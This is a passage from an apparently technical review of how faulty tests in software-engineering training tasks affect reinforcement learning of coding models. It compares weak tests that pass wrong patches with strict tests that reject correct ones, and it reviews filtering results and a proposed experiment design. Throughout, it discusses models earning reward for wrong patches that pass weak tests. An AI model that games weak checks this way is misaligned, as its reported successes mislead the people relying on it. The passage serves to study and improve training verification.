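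Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their held-out scores therefore can't show whether the policy writes fewer wrong patches that pass. The same problem could have led Liu and colleagues to underestimate the gain they measured. But the regrading result doesn't depend on the benchmarks, and it also showed very little change. Any hidden benefit in the SWE-Gym experiment was probably small, at least for the faults that the new tests can detect.

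Regrading the trained models' held-out patches would give a more direct answer. The strengthened SWE-ABS tests already cover SWE-bench Verified, so researchers could run them on patches from both arms of either experiment with little extra work.

### Dropping whole tasks

Several teams have filtered out faulty tasks instead of repairing them. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team used its model judge to remove tasks with unclear instructions or tests that didn't match the instructions. It then trained a version of Qwen-Turbo by reinforcement learning, with and without the filter. Filtering improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro but left scores on SWE-bench Verified about the same. The team published training curves but didn't state the size of the gains. It also found that tasks an earlier model never solved were much more likely to be low quality, which agrees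 with the SWE-Gym audit.

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) reports a much larger effect in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate successful attempts. The researchers sampled 5,000 SWE-rebench tasks and collected DeepSeek-V4-Flash's passing attempts at them. Qwen3.5-9B-Base scored 54.4% on SWE-bench Verified after training on all 2,309 attempts. The same base model scored 66.2% after training on only the 1,087 attempts that remained once their filter removed tasks with unclear issues or inadequate tests.

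The cause of that gain is unclear. The filter counts both overly strict and overly weak tests as inadequate. In imitation learning, an overly strict test mostly just removes a correct attempt from the data, so dropping such tasks should not help much. Five other filters gave scores between 51.0% and 57.8%, and one of them did worse than using all the data.

Liu and colleagues also compared training on 7,500 tasks that had passed their audit with training on 7,500 from the same collections, about nine in ten of which had failed it. The model trained on the tasks that passed did better at all five checkpoints. The comparison probably exaggerates what filtering would gain in practice, because fewer tasks fail in ordinary collections. Of the tasks that passed the admission check, 42% also passed the audit.

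In that comparison, the model also mastered the better tasks faster, with 35.3% of them mastered by update 250 compared with 23.8% of the others. With strengthened tests, it had mastered the better set more slowly. Rewards tend to rise when developers remove tests that reject correct patches and fall when they remove tests that accept wrong ones, so a higher training reward doesn't show that the tests are better.

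### Which error costs more

In the controlled experiments described earlier, false positives usually did more harm than false negatives. The main exception was school mathematics problems with random errors.

In repository tasks, the evidence that false negatives harm training is stronger. Replacing the tasks that had these errors improved scores on two benchmarks over three runs. Gupta and Joshi report a similar result in mathematics, where giving credit for wrongly rejected answers raised a model's score from 51.8 to 54.5. Liu and colleagues found a larger gain from removing false positives, but their experiment was repeated less thoroughly.

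Zhang and colleagues removed or repaired nearly all the tasks in which they found false negatives, but their new tests caught only a quarter of the false positives. A fair comparison would remove similar amounts of each error, so these findings don't show that false negatives are the more harmful error in repositories.

The audits also differ on which error is more common. Liu and colleagues found tests that were too weak on 30.0% of tasks and too strict on 17.6%, but they gave each task only one verdict, so a task with both faults counted once. Zhang and colleagues found overly strict tests on 55% of tasks. They had a passing patch for 432 of the audited tasks, and 224 of those (52%) had at least one false positive. Many tasks probably have both faults.

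To settle the question, researchers could prepare four versions of the same tasks: one with the original tests and issues, one with only the false negatives repaired, one with only the false positives repaired, and one with both repaired. They would choose the repairs so that each kind changes the same number of rewards on the untrained model's attempts. Otherwise the experiment would mostly measure which kind of error the researchers were better at finding.

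The number of runs matters as much as the design. In the SWE-Gym experiment, scores on SWE-bench Verified varied between runs with a standard deviation of roughly 1.5 points. With that much variation, five runs of each of the four versions would give about an 80% chance of detecting a two-point effect of either repair. If each run used as much compute as Zhang and colleagues' runs, the 20 runs would take about 3,400 to 8,000 GPU-hours, and proportionally more if training lasted longer than 80 updates.

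The researchers would also need to grade the held-out patches with stronger tests than the benchmarks use, and have people review a sample of the passes. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and using more than one family of models; both repository experiments used only Qwen models. In runs of several hundred updates, the scores over time would also help show whether false positives only slow learning or limit it. If they only slow it, the scores with and without false positives should converge as training continues.
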